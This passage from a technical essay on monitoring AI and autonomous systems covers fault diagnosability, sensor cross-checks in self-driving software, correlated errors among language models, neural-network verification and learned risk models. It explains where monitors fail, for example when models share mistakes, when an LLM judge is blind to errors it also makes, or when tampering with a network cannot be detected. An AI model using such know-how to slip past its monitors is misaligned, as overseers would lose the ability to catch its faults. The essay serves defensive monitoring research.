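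Two processors are too few to identify one fault, because if each reports the other as faulty, either could be the faulty one. Three are too few to identify two faults. Suppose A and B are both faulty, A passes B, B fails C, and C correctly fails A. These reports match the last row of the table, so a program designed for a single fault would identify C, the only healthy processor, as faulty.

In general, identifying *t* faults takes at least 2*t* + 1 processors. With only 2*t*, the processors could split into two equal halves, each passing its own members and failing the other's. The reports would then be the same whichever half was faulty.

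To identify up to *t* faults, each processor must also be tested by at least *t* others. Antonante and colleagues give the example of five processors in a ring, each testing only the next. Five processors would satisfy the counting rule for two faults, but only the first processor tests the second. If the first is faulty and passes the second, the reports can be the same whether or not the second is also faulty.

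The third condition prevents large groups from having too little contact with the rest. For every *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* processors must together test more than *p* processors outside the group. A system that meets all three conditions is *t*-diagnosable, and an algorithm can then find the faulty processors in polynomial time.

### Comparing a car's sensors

Some parts of a self-driving car estimate the same quantity through different computations. For example, a camera, an inertial sensor and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) can each be used to estimate how far the car has just moved. A crowded street may distort the camera's estimate without affecting the inertial sensor's, so comparing the two can expose the error.

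Antonante and colleagues later organised such comparisons into a *diagnostic graph* (preprint 2022, journal version 2023). The graph lists the ways in which each module and each output can fail, and links every test to the failures that could affect its result. It also includes known relationships, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. The designer must know which failures are possible, but can add an "unknown" failure for anything not on the list.

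They applied the method to Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. One neural network detects obstacles in camera images and another detects them in LiDAR data. The radar produces its own detections, and a fourth module, sensor fusion, combines the three lists of obstacles.

Each of the four lists can be wrong in three ways. It can miss an obstacle or include one that isn't there, give a position off by more than 2.5 metres, or give the wrong type of obstacle. The monitor checks each of the six pairs of lists for each kind of error, which makes 18 tests. For example, a test fails if the camera and radar lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area both sensors cover.

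The guarantee depends on how reliable these tests are. Antonante and colleagues consider three assumptions, and under all of them a test passes if both lists are right.

| Assumption | If one list is wrong | If both lists are wrong | Simultaneous failures the monitor can always identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | test fails | test fails | up to 5 |
| Weak-OR | test fails | test may pass | up to 3 |
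| Weaker-OR | test may pass | test may pass | none |

The OR assumption is hard to satisfy because, as Antonante and colleagues point out, two classifiers trained on similar data may give the same wrong label. Under Weaker-OR, every test could pass no matter what had failed, so there is no guarantee of detecting a fault.

Under Weak-OR, the guarantee covers at most three failures, so it does not cover a case where both the camera and LiDAR networks miss the same pedestrian. The graph counts each miss as two failures, one in the output and one in the module that produced it, which makes four in total.

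### Working out which module failed

A monitor can interpret the test results by looking for the smallest set of failures that could explain them. If the camera's list disagrees with the other three, a single bad list explains all the disagreements, so the monitor identifies the camera as faulty. In the Apollo experiments, this method used the Weaker-OR assumption, ignored passed tests, and was not guaranteed to find the right module.

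The second method uses probabilities. It learns from labelled examples how often each test catches a failure and how often it gives a false alarm, then looks for the most likely combination of failures. In the *Noisy-OR* model, each failure that is present has a probability p_d of making the test fail, and each one that is absent has a smaller probability p_a of doing so by mistake. The probability that the test passes is

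P(pass) = product of (1 − p_d) over the failures present × product of (1 − p_a) over those absent

Suppose a test covers two possible failures, with p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.05 for both. It passes about 90% of the time if neither is present, 9.5% if one is present and 1% if both are. Under this formula, two failures are easier to detect than one. But if two detectors miss the same pedestrian, their lists agree and the test passes, so the formula is wrong in the case where its accuracy matters most for the monitor.

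The third method trains a graph neural network, which processes data arranged as linked points, to predict the failures directly from the test results. It needs labelled examples too, and its reasoning is harder to inspect.

### Results on simulated roads

Antonante and colleagues tested the methods in LGSVL, a driving simulator that provides the true position of every obstacle. They designed ten scenarios, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys in the road. They varied the weather and time of day, and ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. They used 1,320 of the 1,650 resulting samples for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final test.

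They also tried two simple rules for comparison. The plain rule blames every module and output that a failed test covers. The ranking rule blames only the less reliable of the two, based on a fixed ranking that puts radar as most reliable and the camera as least.

The table shows accuracy on the test samples. The first three columns of figures show how often a method correctly judged whether each failure was present. The last column shows how often it correctly judged whether there was any fault, averaged over outputs and modules.

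| Method | All failures | Output failures | Module failures | Any fault at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.30% | 96.72% | 83.03% | 76.67% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.84% | 96.46% | 81.97% | 76.67% |
| Ranking rule | 92.39% | 94.65% | 85.61% | 89.09% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.06% | 93.69% | 83.18% | 89.09% |
| Plain rule | 84.85% | 89.09% | 72.12% | 89.09% |

The probabilistic method was the most accurate at identifying individual failures, but it got only 24 more judgments right than the ranking rule out of 2,640 (16 possible failures in each of 165 samples). The ranking rule was better at identifying faulty modules. The probabilistic method missed about a third of the failures that were present, but its accuracy was still high because accuracy also counts failures correctly judged absent.

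The simple rules were better at detecting whether anything was wrong. They raise an alarm as soon as any test fails, whereas the probabilistic method sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule is enough for detection, and recommend the probabilistic method for identifying what failed.

The journal version also reports results by scenario for monitors that combine two consecutive samples. The probabilistic method found every output failure when another vehicle cut in from the left, but only 34% on a road with traffic cones. An average over all ten scenarios is therefore a poor predictor of how the monitor would do on a particular road.

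### A limit on future mistakes

Because the probabilistic and learned methods can make mistakes, Antonante and colleagues also calculate a *probably approximately correct* bound. It uses a method's mistakes on labelled samples to limit the average number it will make in future:

average future mistakes ≤ average mistakes on the samples + N × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here N is the number of possible failures, m is the number of samples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For Apollo, N is 16. With the 165 test samples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.7. The probabilistic method made about 1.1 mistakes per sample, so the bound is about 2.8 mistakes per sample. Cutting the last term to 0.17 would take 16,500 samples.

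The bound also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same conditions as future driving. The simulated samples came from deliberately difficult scenarios, and some were only 0.3 seconds apart, so they were unlikely to be independent. The result therefore doesn't apply to ordinary roads, and a much larger sample of the same kind wouldn't change that. The journal version lists tests on real-world data as future work.

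### The deer that two detectors missed

In a separate test, a deer crossed the road in front of the simulated car, a scenario that was not in the monitor's training data. The radar detected the deer but the camera network did not, so their lists differed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

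Over ten runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms. The computation added almost no delay, since all the methods took less than five milliseconds per sample except one graph neural network, which took about 20.

But the first alarm then stopped for a few metres. The deer had moved out of the radar's view and into the LiDAR's, and the LiDAR network missed it too. The camera and LiDAR lists now matched, with no deer in either, so every test passed. The alarm returned only when the deer came back into the radar's view. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding a test that flags an obstacle's sudden disappearance, which would use the earlier radar detection to cover the gap.

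### How shared causes weaken the guarantee

The 2*t* + 1 rule allows faulty components to agree with one another, as A and B did when they made C look faulty. But it assumes that no more than *t* components are faulty at once, and a shared cause can make more than *t* fail together.

Suppose three components each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about 3 times in 10,000. If half of each component's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once, such as fog or a gap in shared training data, all three fail together at least 50 times in 10,000. Testing each component separately would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 1% of the time.

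Deliberate attacks can also make several inputs fail together. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a related rule for monitors with noise-free measurements. Such a monitor can keep a system safe from an attacker who controls *q* inputs if and only if, after losing any 2*q* inputs, the remaining ones would still be enough to tell whether the system is safe.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

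An operator could apply the same idea to language models by asking several of them the same question and raising an alarm if they disagree. The check works only if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by the AI company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

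| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some models from different companies were almost interchangeable. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on roughly 3,100 of the HELM questions (about 22%), and they gave different wrong answers to only about four of these. Kim and colleagues know of no public information that links the two models.

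Choosing models from different companies reduced shared mistakes only slightly. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. When one model in a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation (a typical difference between models), this agreement rose by about 5.5 points. An operator who picks the two most accurate models may therefore pick two that share many mistakes.

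Models may also make the same mistakes for reasons other than shared training. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than by chance. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. This might explain part of the link with accuracy. Plausible wrong answers are still a problem for a monitor, because the agreement looks the same whatever its cause.

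The percentages also don't show how many errors a comparison would miss, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. If the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of that half, the comparison misses 30% of the first model's errors. If the second model is wrong on only 20% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer no more often than chance would predict on HELM, the comparison misses about 7%.

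Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underestimated models that were better than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. As a monitor, such a judge would miss faults in weaker models and raise false alarms about stronger ones. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the error rates for each pair of judge and model.

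The models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the data can't show whether shared errors have continued to rise with accuracy. If they have, newer models would be less useful as checks on one another.

### Choosing components that fail differently

Models with different training can still fail together if they read the same source, such as the retailer's stale index. The radar detected the deer because it used a different kind of signal from the camera. The retailer could similarly look for a component that doesn't rely on the index, such as the software that decides whether to accept a returned parcel. If that software takes its 14-day limit from the company's order database, the monitor can compare the two numbers and raise an alarm when they differ. With only these two sources, the monitor could detect that one was wrong but not which.

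The retailer should also check that the two sources are separate. It could stop the rebuild job in a test copy of the system, change the return period, and see whether the monitor raises an alarm. If the returns software also reads the policy from the index, both sources will still give 30 days and the monitor will raise no alarm.

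## Why do these proofs fail for systems without a compact model?

Comparing components requires no model of how any of them works, but its guarantee depends on how many fail together. Searching the coupled twin model gives a stronger guarantee because it covers every run that the twin model allows. In theory, an engineer could apply this search to a language model. Cimatti and colleagues proved their theorem about critical pairs for any system with finite sets of states, inputs and outputs, and a language model with a limited context running on a digital computer meets that condition.

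These proofs fail when the engineer cannot supply the inputs a solver needs. The table compares those inputs for a spacecraft valve and an agent built on a large language model.

| What the engineer supplies | Spacecraft valve | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| A description of each step that a solver can simplify | A few short formulas | Billions of weights with no known pattern |
| A mark on every faulty state | "Stuck open" and "stuck closed" are modes in the model | Whether an answer is wrong can depend on facts outside the network |
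| A list of what the surroundings can do | A few commands, such as open and close | Users, tools and web pages can send almost any text |
| Grounds for believing that the model includes every real run | Knowledge of how valves fail, and tests of real ones | Often only a record of past runs |

These proofs rarely fail for lack of observations. An operator can log every question, search and reply, which is far more data than a valve's two position sensors provide.

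### Size and structure

The obvious obstacle seems to be size. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a context of only 1,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible values, and two copies have 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pairs of values. By comparison, the model of the Martian propellant plant had around 10⁵⁵ states.

But a solver can handle enormous systems if they have the right structure. Suppose 17,000 lamps each have a sensor that shows whether the lamp works. Together they have 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ states, which is more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. If two runs give the same sensor readings, every lamp must be in the same condition in both, so there is no critical pair. The same argument applies to each lamp, and the solver can split its formula into 17,000 tiny ones. The propellant plant, by contrast, was easy because every state was within three steps of the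 start.

The formula for a language model doesn't split up like this. Any token in the context can affect the next one, and an ordinary dense model uses nearly every weight in at least one multiplication to compute that next token. Meta's open model Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights. Training adjusted them to fit data, and nobody knows of a pattern in them that would let a solver handle millions at a time.

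A proof can still cover a model of this size if the solver doesn't need the weights to answer the question. Operators spread large models over many chips, and a mistake in dividing up the work can spoil the output without causing an error message. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a program that looks for such mistakes. Scalify takes two diagrams of the model's operations, one for a single device and one for many, and rewrites them using rules that preserve their meaning. If this shows that the two diagrams have equivalent outputs, the distributed version computes the same thing as the original.

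Scalify took 2 minutes and 37 seconds to do this for Llama-3.1-405B on a six-core machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. The model's weights would fill about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, but Scalify doesn't need them, because it reasons about operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers, whatever the numbers are. It also works through the model one layer at a time and reuses its results, since most of the 126 layers have the same form. Without this division into layers, it ran out of resources even on a model with 8 billion weights.

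Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan and Xia, 2026) compares versions of a model written for two software frameworks. Its tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight further problems that developers confirmed. Engineers can look for such faults in full-size models before deployment. But a proof that ignores the weights would also succeed if all the weights were random numbers, so it can't show that a model gives good answers.

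### Two copies of a neural network

If the answer depends on the weights, the solver has to work with them. Researchers have done this for small networks, often to prove *global robustness*, which means that similar inputs always lead to similar outputs. For a network f, the requirement is

|x − x′| ≤ ε → |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

for every pair of inputs x and x′ in a chosen region. Here ε is the largest change allowed in any input value, and δ is the largest acceptable change in an output. The solver runs two copies of the network on nearly identical inputs and looks for outputs that are too far apart. In the coupled twin model, by contrast, the observations match and only one copy has failed.

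Most of these networks use *ReLU* neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore linear in each of two cases, which solvers handle well. But 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, and adding a second copy of the network squares that number.

Verifiers avoid going through all the combinations by calculating a range for each neuron that is sure to include every value it can take. The range may also include values it can't take. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, illustrate the calculation with a tiny network whose output is

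max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 2, but the calculated range runs from 0 to 3. If an engineer asked whether the output could reach 2.5, the verifier could not rule it out. Splitting the problem in two solves this. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is 2x₁, and otherwise it is x₁ + x₂, so neither case allows more than 2. *Branch and bound* is a method that keeps splitting a problem in this way until every part has a clear answer or time runs out.

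The verifier also has to track how far apart the two copies are. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a value between −1 and 1 in both copies, and the two values differ by at most 0.1. The outputs also differ by at most 0.1, because a ReLU neuron never widens a gap. But if the verifier bounds each copy separately, it gets only a range of 0 to 1 for each output, which allows a difference of up to 1. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) therefore adds a variable for the gap at every hidden neuron, whereas an earlier encoding linked the copies only at their inputs and outputs.

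Tracking these gaps has let verifiers handle larger networks. Athavale and colleagues study a version of global robustness that requires stable answers only where the network is confident. They report that the earlier method for checking this property had handled networks of up to 15 ReLU neurons. Their own tool proved it for a network with 500 ReLU neurons, which recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor readings. For changes of up to 0.001 in each reading, the proof took about 1.4 seconds and covered the network's whole input range.

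A smaller network, which had 300 neurons in six layers and gave advice on avoiding collisions between aircraft, took much longer to verify. The proof took about three minutes at a confidence threshold of 99% and almost two hours at 70%, and it hit the two-hour limit at 60%. Structure again mattered more than the number of neurons. This network was deeper than the activity network, whose trainers had used a technique that makes verification easier by pushing weights towards zero. Even the activity network's proof timed out at a threshold of 90% when the allowed change rose to 0.01.

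*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger networks. The table adds the problems that an existing approximate method solved to those that only the paper's branch-and-bound method solved.

| Network's task | Neurons | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 109 |
| Handwritten digits, simpler network | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
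| Small photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits, larger network | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |

Altogether they solved 319 of 817 problems, or 39%, with time limits between seven minutes and two hours. Each problem about digits or photographs also covered only images in which every pixel's brightness was within 12 levels, out of 256, of its brightness in one starting image.

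Solvers can also compare two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy. According to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), ordinary verifiers have difficulty tightly bounding the difference between them. Methods that follow the difference from layer to layer do better when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) joins a network to a copy of one of its parts, gives both the same input, and checks that their outputs stay close.

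### Proving that two networks don't fail together

For small networks, a solver can check in advance whether two components would fail together. Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022), in *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, trained ten networks, each with about 24,000 weights, to read handwritten digits. They gave two networks the same input and asked a solver whether any image very close to a known "0" would make both give a wrong answer.

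Such questions typically took a few seconds to answer for pairs of networks, and only about 1% hit the time limit. For five networks at once, 35% were still unanswered after 24 hours.

In 108,000 checks on images of digits and clothes, the solver found 49,978 cases in which two networks could fail together. The best of three faster search methods, which change an image step by step to increase the networks' errors, found 27,703 and so missed almost half of the shared failures. Amir and colleagues also used the results to replace networks that often failed alongside others, and the resulting groups usually resisted small changes to the image better.

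The check counts a shared failure even if one network classifies the "0" as a 2 and the other as a 7. A monitor that compared the two answers would detect that case. To test such a monitor, an engineer could instead use the solver to find images on which both networks give the same wrong digit.

### Gaps between the proof and the program

Most of these proofs treat a network as exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Checking the actual program is harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the success rate of general software verifiers fell below 10% on programs that contained whole networks. Verifiers can also have bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier programs for certifying a network's answers as robust could wrongly certify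 some answers. They wrote a replacement and formally verified its code.

Inspecting the weights also won't reveal every kind of tampering. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some networks can be altered in ways no efficient test can detect.

The robustness proofs also cover only a single pass from input to output. An agent may make thousands of passes in one conversation, and each token it writes becomes part of its next input. A search for critical pairs would have to follow two such conversations side by side.

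### A wrong answer is not a state of the network

A robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that answers "30 days" to every question is perfectly robust, because changing the input never changes the output. A solver also needs a definition of which runs are faulty to look for critical pairs.

The retailer's agent shows why the network alone can't supply this information. Suppose one customer asks about returns on Tuesday, before the policy changes, and another asks the same question on Friday, after it changes. The search finds the same page both times, and the language model goes through exactly the same calculation and replies "30 days", which is right on Tuesday but wrong on Friday. Any rule that identifies faults from the network's internal state alone must treat the two replies alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

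An engineer can solve this problem by adding the current policy to the model. The fault is then a mismatch between the number in the reply and the number in the policy. This works because somebody has written down the retailer's policy in a definite form. If a customer asks whether a pair of boots will suit a walking holiday in Scotland, no database holds the correct answer for the solver to compare with the reply.

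Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) point out in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that networks typically learn from labelled examples, without a formal definition of correct behaviour. Amir and colleagues got round this by assuming that any image very close to an image of a "0" is also a "0". That is reasonable for tiny changes in brightness, but it only extends a label that a person has already given. The assumption doesn't work for text, because adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

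Some faults are much easier to mark, such as a breach of the rule that a supervisor must approve large refunds, because checking for one needs no judgement about the quality of a reply. Other tasks fall between such rules and open-ended advice, and people can judge them but can't fully define them. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes a gap between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. It attributes this gap partly to AI systems taking over decisions that used to rely on human intuition or ethical judgement.

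A partial definition still has some use if the engineer reports the result accurately. If the model marks only wrong return periods as faults, a successful search shows only that a monitor can detect wrong return periods, because the model counts runs with other bad answers as healthy.

### Surroundings that nobody has modelled

The spacecraft models include what the outside world can do to the equipment, mostly a short list of commands. But an agent's users can type anything, its tools can return new kinds of data, and the web pages it reads can change overnight.

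Rueß and Burton discuss this problem for cars that brake automatically in an emergency. Engineers could list road situations they know to be safe, then try to prove that braking always takes the car from one situation on the list to another. The proof would cover only the situations they had thought of, because they can't list every situation on an open road and the mix of situations changes over time.

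An engineer could instead assume that the surroundings can do anything. That would cover every real user and web page, but it would also tend to produce critical pairs. For example, suppose an agent that summarises product pages has a fault that makes it drop the word "not". It reads "This toy is not suitable for children under three" and writes that the toy is suitable. A healthy agent could write the same summary of a page that does recommend the toy for young children. If the monitor receives only the summaries, the two runs form a critical pair.

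The monitor can distinguish this pair if it also receives the page, because the two pages are different. So part of the problem with unpredictable surroundings is that they are hidden from the monitor, and logging what the agent reads can fix that part. But the log doesn't specify what the agent should do with each page. The engineer knows what a healthy summary would say in this example, but two healthy agents might summarise a long legal document quite differently.

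For systems that perceive the physical world, someone also has to connect the terms in the model to what the sensors record. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that this connection is often incomplete in open surroundings. An engineer can prove that a car stops whenever the model's "pedestrian" symbol is present, but the proof does not help if the vision network fails to produce that symbol for a person in a carnival costume.

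### Can a detector recognise unfamiliar inputs?

An operator who can't list everything that might happen in a system's surroundings could try to detect when something new happens. In *out-of-distribution detection*, a program learns from familiar inputs and flags any later input that seems unlike them. If it worked perfectly, engineers could prove the properties they need for familiar inputs and rely on the detector to catch the rest.

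No detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input. A useful detector has to accept some inputs, and if the unfamiliar ones are all among those, it will miss every one. The same input can also come from both a familiar and an unfamiliar source. Suppose the retailer opens a second shop with different rules, and the new shop's customers start using the same agent. Customers of both shops may ask about returning shoes in exactly the same words, so a detector given only the question can't be right about both.

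In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a program that trains only on familiar inputs can get as close as desired to the best possible detector, given enough examples. They proved that it can't if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may follow any distribution, or in some more restricted settings.

The main reply to this pessimistic result, from the same paper, is that some of the conditions behind the impossibility proofs may not hold in practice, and that learning is possible under other conditions. These include cases where the two kinds of input never overlap and only finitely many inputs exist.

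Knowing that text of limited length has finitely many possible values is little help without further assumptions. Suppose there are a million familiar inputs, all equally likely. After a million random examples, a program will not have seen about 37% of these inputs, and if it flags everything it hasn't seen, it will flag all of them. A program that learned by memorising would need a number of examples comparable to the number of familiar inputs, which is far too large for text.

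Useful detectors therefore assume that new inputs of a familiar kind resemble earlier ones in some measurable way. Whether that assumption holds depends on the inputs that arrive. The retailer could test a detector on questions in other languages, or about products the retailer doesn't sell, and measure how many the detector catches. The results would apply to similar questions, but other kinds of unfamiliar input would need their own tests.

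Even a perfect detector would miss the retailer's stale index, since the customer's question was a familiar one.

### What a simpler model has to include

Engineers don't need an exact model to prove something about a monitor. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, objects that the term "digital twin" suggests an exact match with the real world, which no model can achieve. A proof can instead use an *abstraction*, a simpler model that only has to include everything the real system can do.

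More precisely, every real run must have a counterpart in the abstraction with the same observations and with faults at the same steps. If this condition holds and the abstraction has no critical pair for a delay of D steps, then the real system has none either. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the real system does have a critical pair. It consists of a faulty run and a healthy run with the same observations until D steps after the fault.
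2. By the condition, both runs have counterparts in the abstraction.
3. The counterpart of the faulty run has the fault at the same step, and the counterpart of the healthy run has no fault.
4. Each counterpart has the same observations as the original run, so the two counterparts also match each other until D steps after the fault.
5. The counterparts are therefore a critical pair in the abstraction, which contradicts the assumption that it has none.

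The engineer can also build the monitor from the abstraction, just as from an exact model. The monitor never raises an alarm on a real healthy run, because the abstraction contains a healthy run with the same observations. If the abstraction has no critical pair for a delay of D steps, the monitor detects every real fault within D steps.

All parts of the condition matter. Suppose an abstraction includes every page that the retailer's search function can return, but assumes that the function always reports the page's version correctly. If the real function can return an old page with a new version number, the abstraction leaves out that observation, and the solver could miss a critical pair that exists in the real system.

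The proof also fails at step 2 if the engineer fits a model to a sample of recorded runs. The sample may be missing one of the two runs in the critical pair, in which case the model may have no equivalent run. Suppose a certain failure occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. A log of 10,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A fitted model may include behaviour that was not in the log, but not necessarily the missing failure. If the solver finds no critical pair in such a model, the result holds for the model's runs but not necessarily for the system's.

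### When a model allows too much

An engineer can be sure of including every real run by allowing every conceivable run. For the retailer's agent, this could mean assuming that the language model might reply to any question with any text. That assumption is certainly true, but it makes the replies useless as evidence.

Suppose the monitor observes every change to the returns policy, along with the agent's questions and replies. A healthy index includes each change within a day. In the faulty system, the rebuild job has stopped permanently. Two days after the policy changes to 14 days, a test question about returns gets the reply "30 days". The table shows how the search result depends on what the abstraction allows the language model to do.

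| The language model may give | Includes every real run? | Could a healthy agent reply "30 days"? | Critical pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the number on the retrieved page | Only if it never misreads a page | No | No |

In the first row, the solver finds two runs that could produce "30 days", one with a stale index and one with a healthy agent that happened to say it. If the real language model would never misread the page, this critical pair is *spurious*, meaning that one of its runs can't happen. The engineer can't easily check this, because nobody has a list of replies that a language model can't give. An expert on the X-34, by contrast, could recognise an impossible rate of pressure change.

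Researchers who verify small networks can identify spurious results more easily, by running the network on the inputs that the solver found. Athavale and colleagues compared their tool with an older one that uses looser approximations. On a network that classifies particles at CERN, the older tool repeatedly reported violations where the new tool proved there were none, and a manual check confirmed that those violations were spurious.

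By contrast, the result in the second row of the table is useful, but it depends on the language model always copying the number correctly. If the model occasionally writes "30 days" after reading a page that gives 14 days, the real system has a critical pair that the abstraction leaves out.

The usual way of generating text makes this worse for a strict proof. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, so unless the operator removes the unlikely ones, it can in principle produce any text. A healthy agent could then give any reply that a faulty one could. As with the search tool's timeouts, the monitor would have to rely on how likely each reply is. To calculate that, the engineer would need to know how often a healthy agent misreads a page, and that rate may vary with the page or question.

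Evidence that doesn't pass through the language model is often a better choice. The retailer could have a small program query the search function directly each day about the delivery page and give the monitor the version number of the page returned. The abstraction can still allow the language model to write anything, because the monitor doesn't use its replies. The rest of the abstraction covers only the editing schedule, the rebuild job and the search function, and is compact enough to search. If the query went through the agent instead, the language model might answer without searching, and the monitor would receive no version number that day.

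Păsăreanu and colleagues take a similar approach to an autonomous aircraft that uses a neural network to interpret camera images. They replace the network with an abstraction that allows worst-case outputs, or with one that gives probabilities, and use a model checker to work out conditions on the outputs that would keep the whole system safe. A monitor checks the real network's outputs against these conditions during operation. Zheng and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating formal proofs on the parts of a system whose correct behaviour engineers can define and check independently.

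The retailer's version-number monitor still can't detect when a language model misreads an up-to-date page, because the version number is the same whether the reply is right or wrong.

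## Can a learned or simulated model take the place of an exact one?

Engineers who can't write an exact model of a system may still have thousands of recorded runs or a working simulation. They can learn a model from the runs, compare the live system with the simulation, or prove properties of an approximate model and monitor whether its assumptions still hold.

### Learning a model by counting

A simple way to learn a model is to choose a few yes-or-no facts about the system and count how often one combination of them follows another. *ProbGuard* (2025) does this for agents built on language models. In one example, the recorded runs include 184 cases where the agent is in a kitchen with the stove off. In 31 of them the stove was on at the next step, so the estimated probability of that change is 31/184, or about 17%. Repeating the count for every combination produces a *Markov chain*, in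 which each combination is a state and each move between states has a probability. A monitor can use the chain to calculate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state.

The calculation assumes that the next state depends only on the current combination of facts. Suppose an interrupted agent is much more likely to leave the stove on, but none of the chosen facts records interruptions. The chain then averages runs with and without interruptions and gives the wrong probability for both. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 184 observations, which give a standard 95% confidence interval for the true probability of about 12% to 23%.

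*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) keeps this uncertainty in the model by using an *interval hidden Markov model*, which has a lower and an upper limit for each probability. In one example, a plane approaches a runway that ground vehicles may cross, and the monitor receives only noisy estimates of the vehicles' positions. The monitor calculates the *risk*, the probability of a collision within a fixed number of steps, given the observations so far. Many combinations of exact probabilities fit within the limits, so the monitor reports the highest risk that any of them gives.

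The engineer chooses the states and the possible moves between them, and the program learns the probabilities from runs that record the full state. Suppose the retailer's engineers want to learn how often a healthy search tool times out, and the true rate is 10%. They start with an interval from 1% to 99% and give it the same weight as 10 observations. A first batch of 100 searches includes 10 timeouts, so the new limits are

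lower limit = (10 × 0.01 + 10) / (10 + 100) ≈ 9.2%

upper limit = (10 × 0.99 + 10) / (10 + 100) ≈ 18.1%

A second batch of 1,000 searches with 100 timeouts narrows the interval to between 9.9% and 10.8%. If a batch's timeout rate falls outside the current interval, the program can give the old data less weight so the limits move faster.

Skurka and colleagues prove that this method's monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor using the true probabilities, as long as those probabilities lie within the intervals. They also prove that the intervals converge on the true probabilities as the number of runs grows, if the engineer has chosen the right states. But convergence doesn't guarantee that the intervals contain the true probabilities after any particular number of runs. In the example, the second batch has about a one in six chance of containing at least 110 timeouts. With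 exactly 110, the interval would be 10.8% to 11.7%, which excludes the true rate.

In experiments, the intervals usually made the monitor more cautious. On a benchmark in which one robot tracks another, an ordinary learned model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the test runs, while the interval model almost never did. The difference can be larger for rare situations. In a benchmark with regions that the training runs rarely reached, the ordinary model rated some high-risk runs as low-risk. The interval model's intervals were still wide in those regions, and it overestimated the risk. Two methods that predicted risk directly from observations, without learning a model, were less accurate with the same amount of data.

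The choice of states mattered too. When Skurka and colleagues hid some of the variables in a snakes-and-ladders game from the learning program, even the interval model underestimated the risk in some runs. Results were also poor for large models. On an airport model with 10,760 states, every learned monitor gave results far from the ideal monitor's, and a model twice that size exceeded the 12-hour time limit. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that collisions were too rare in the training runs.

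### State machines built from agents' runs

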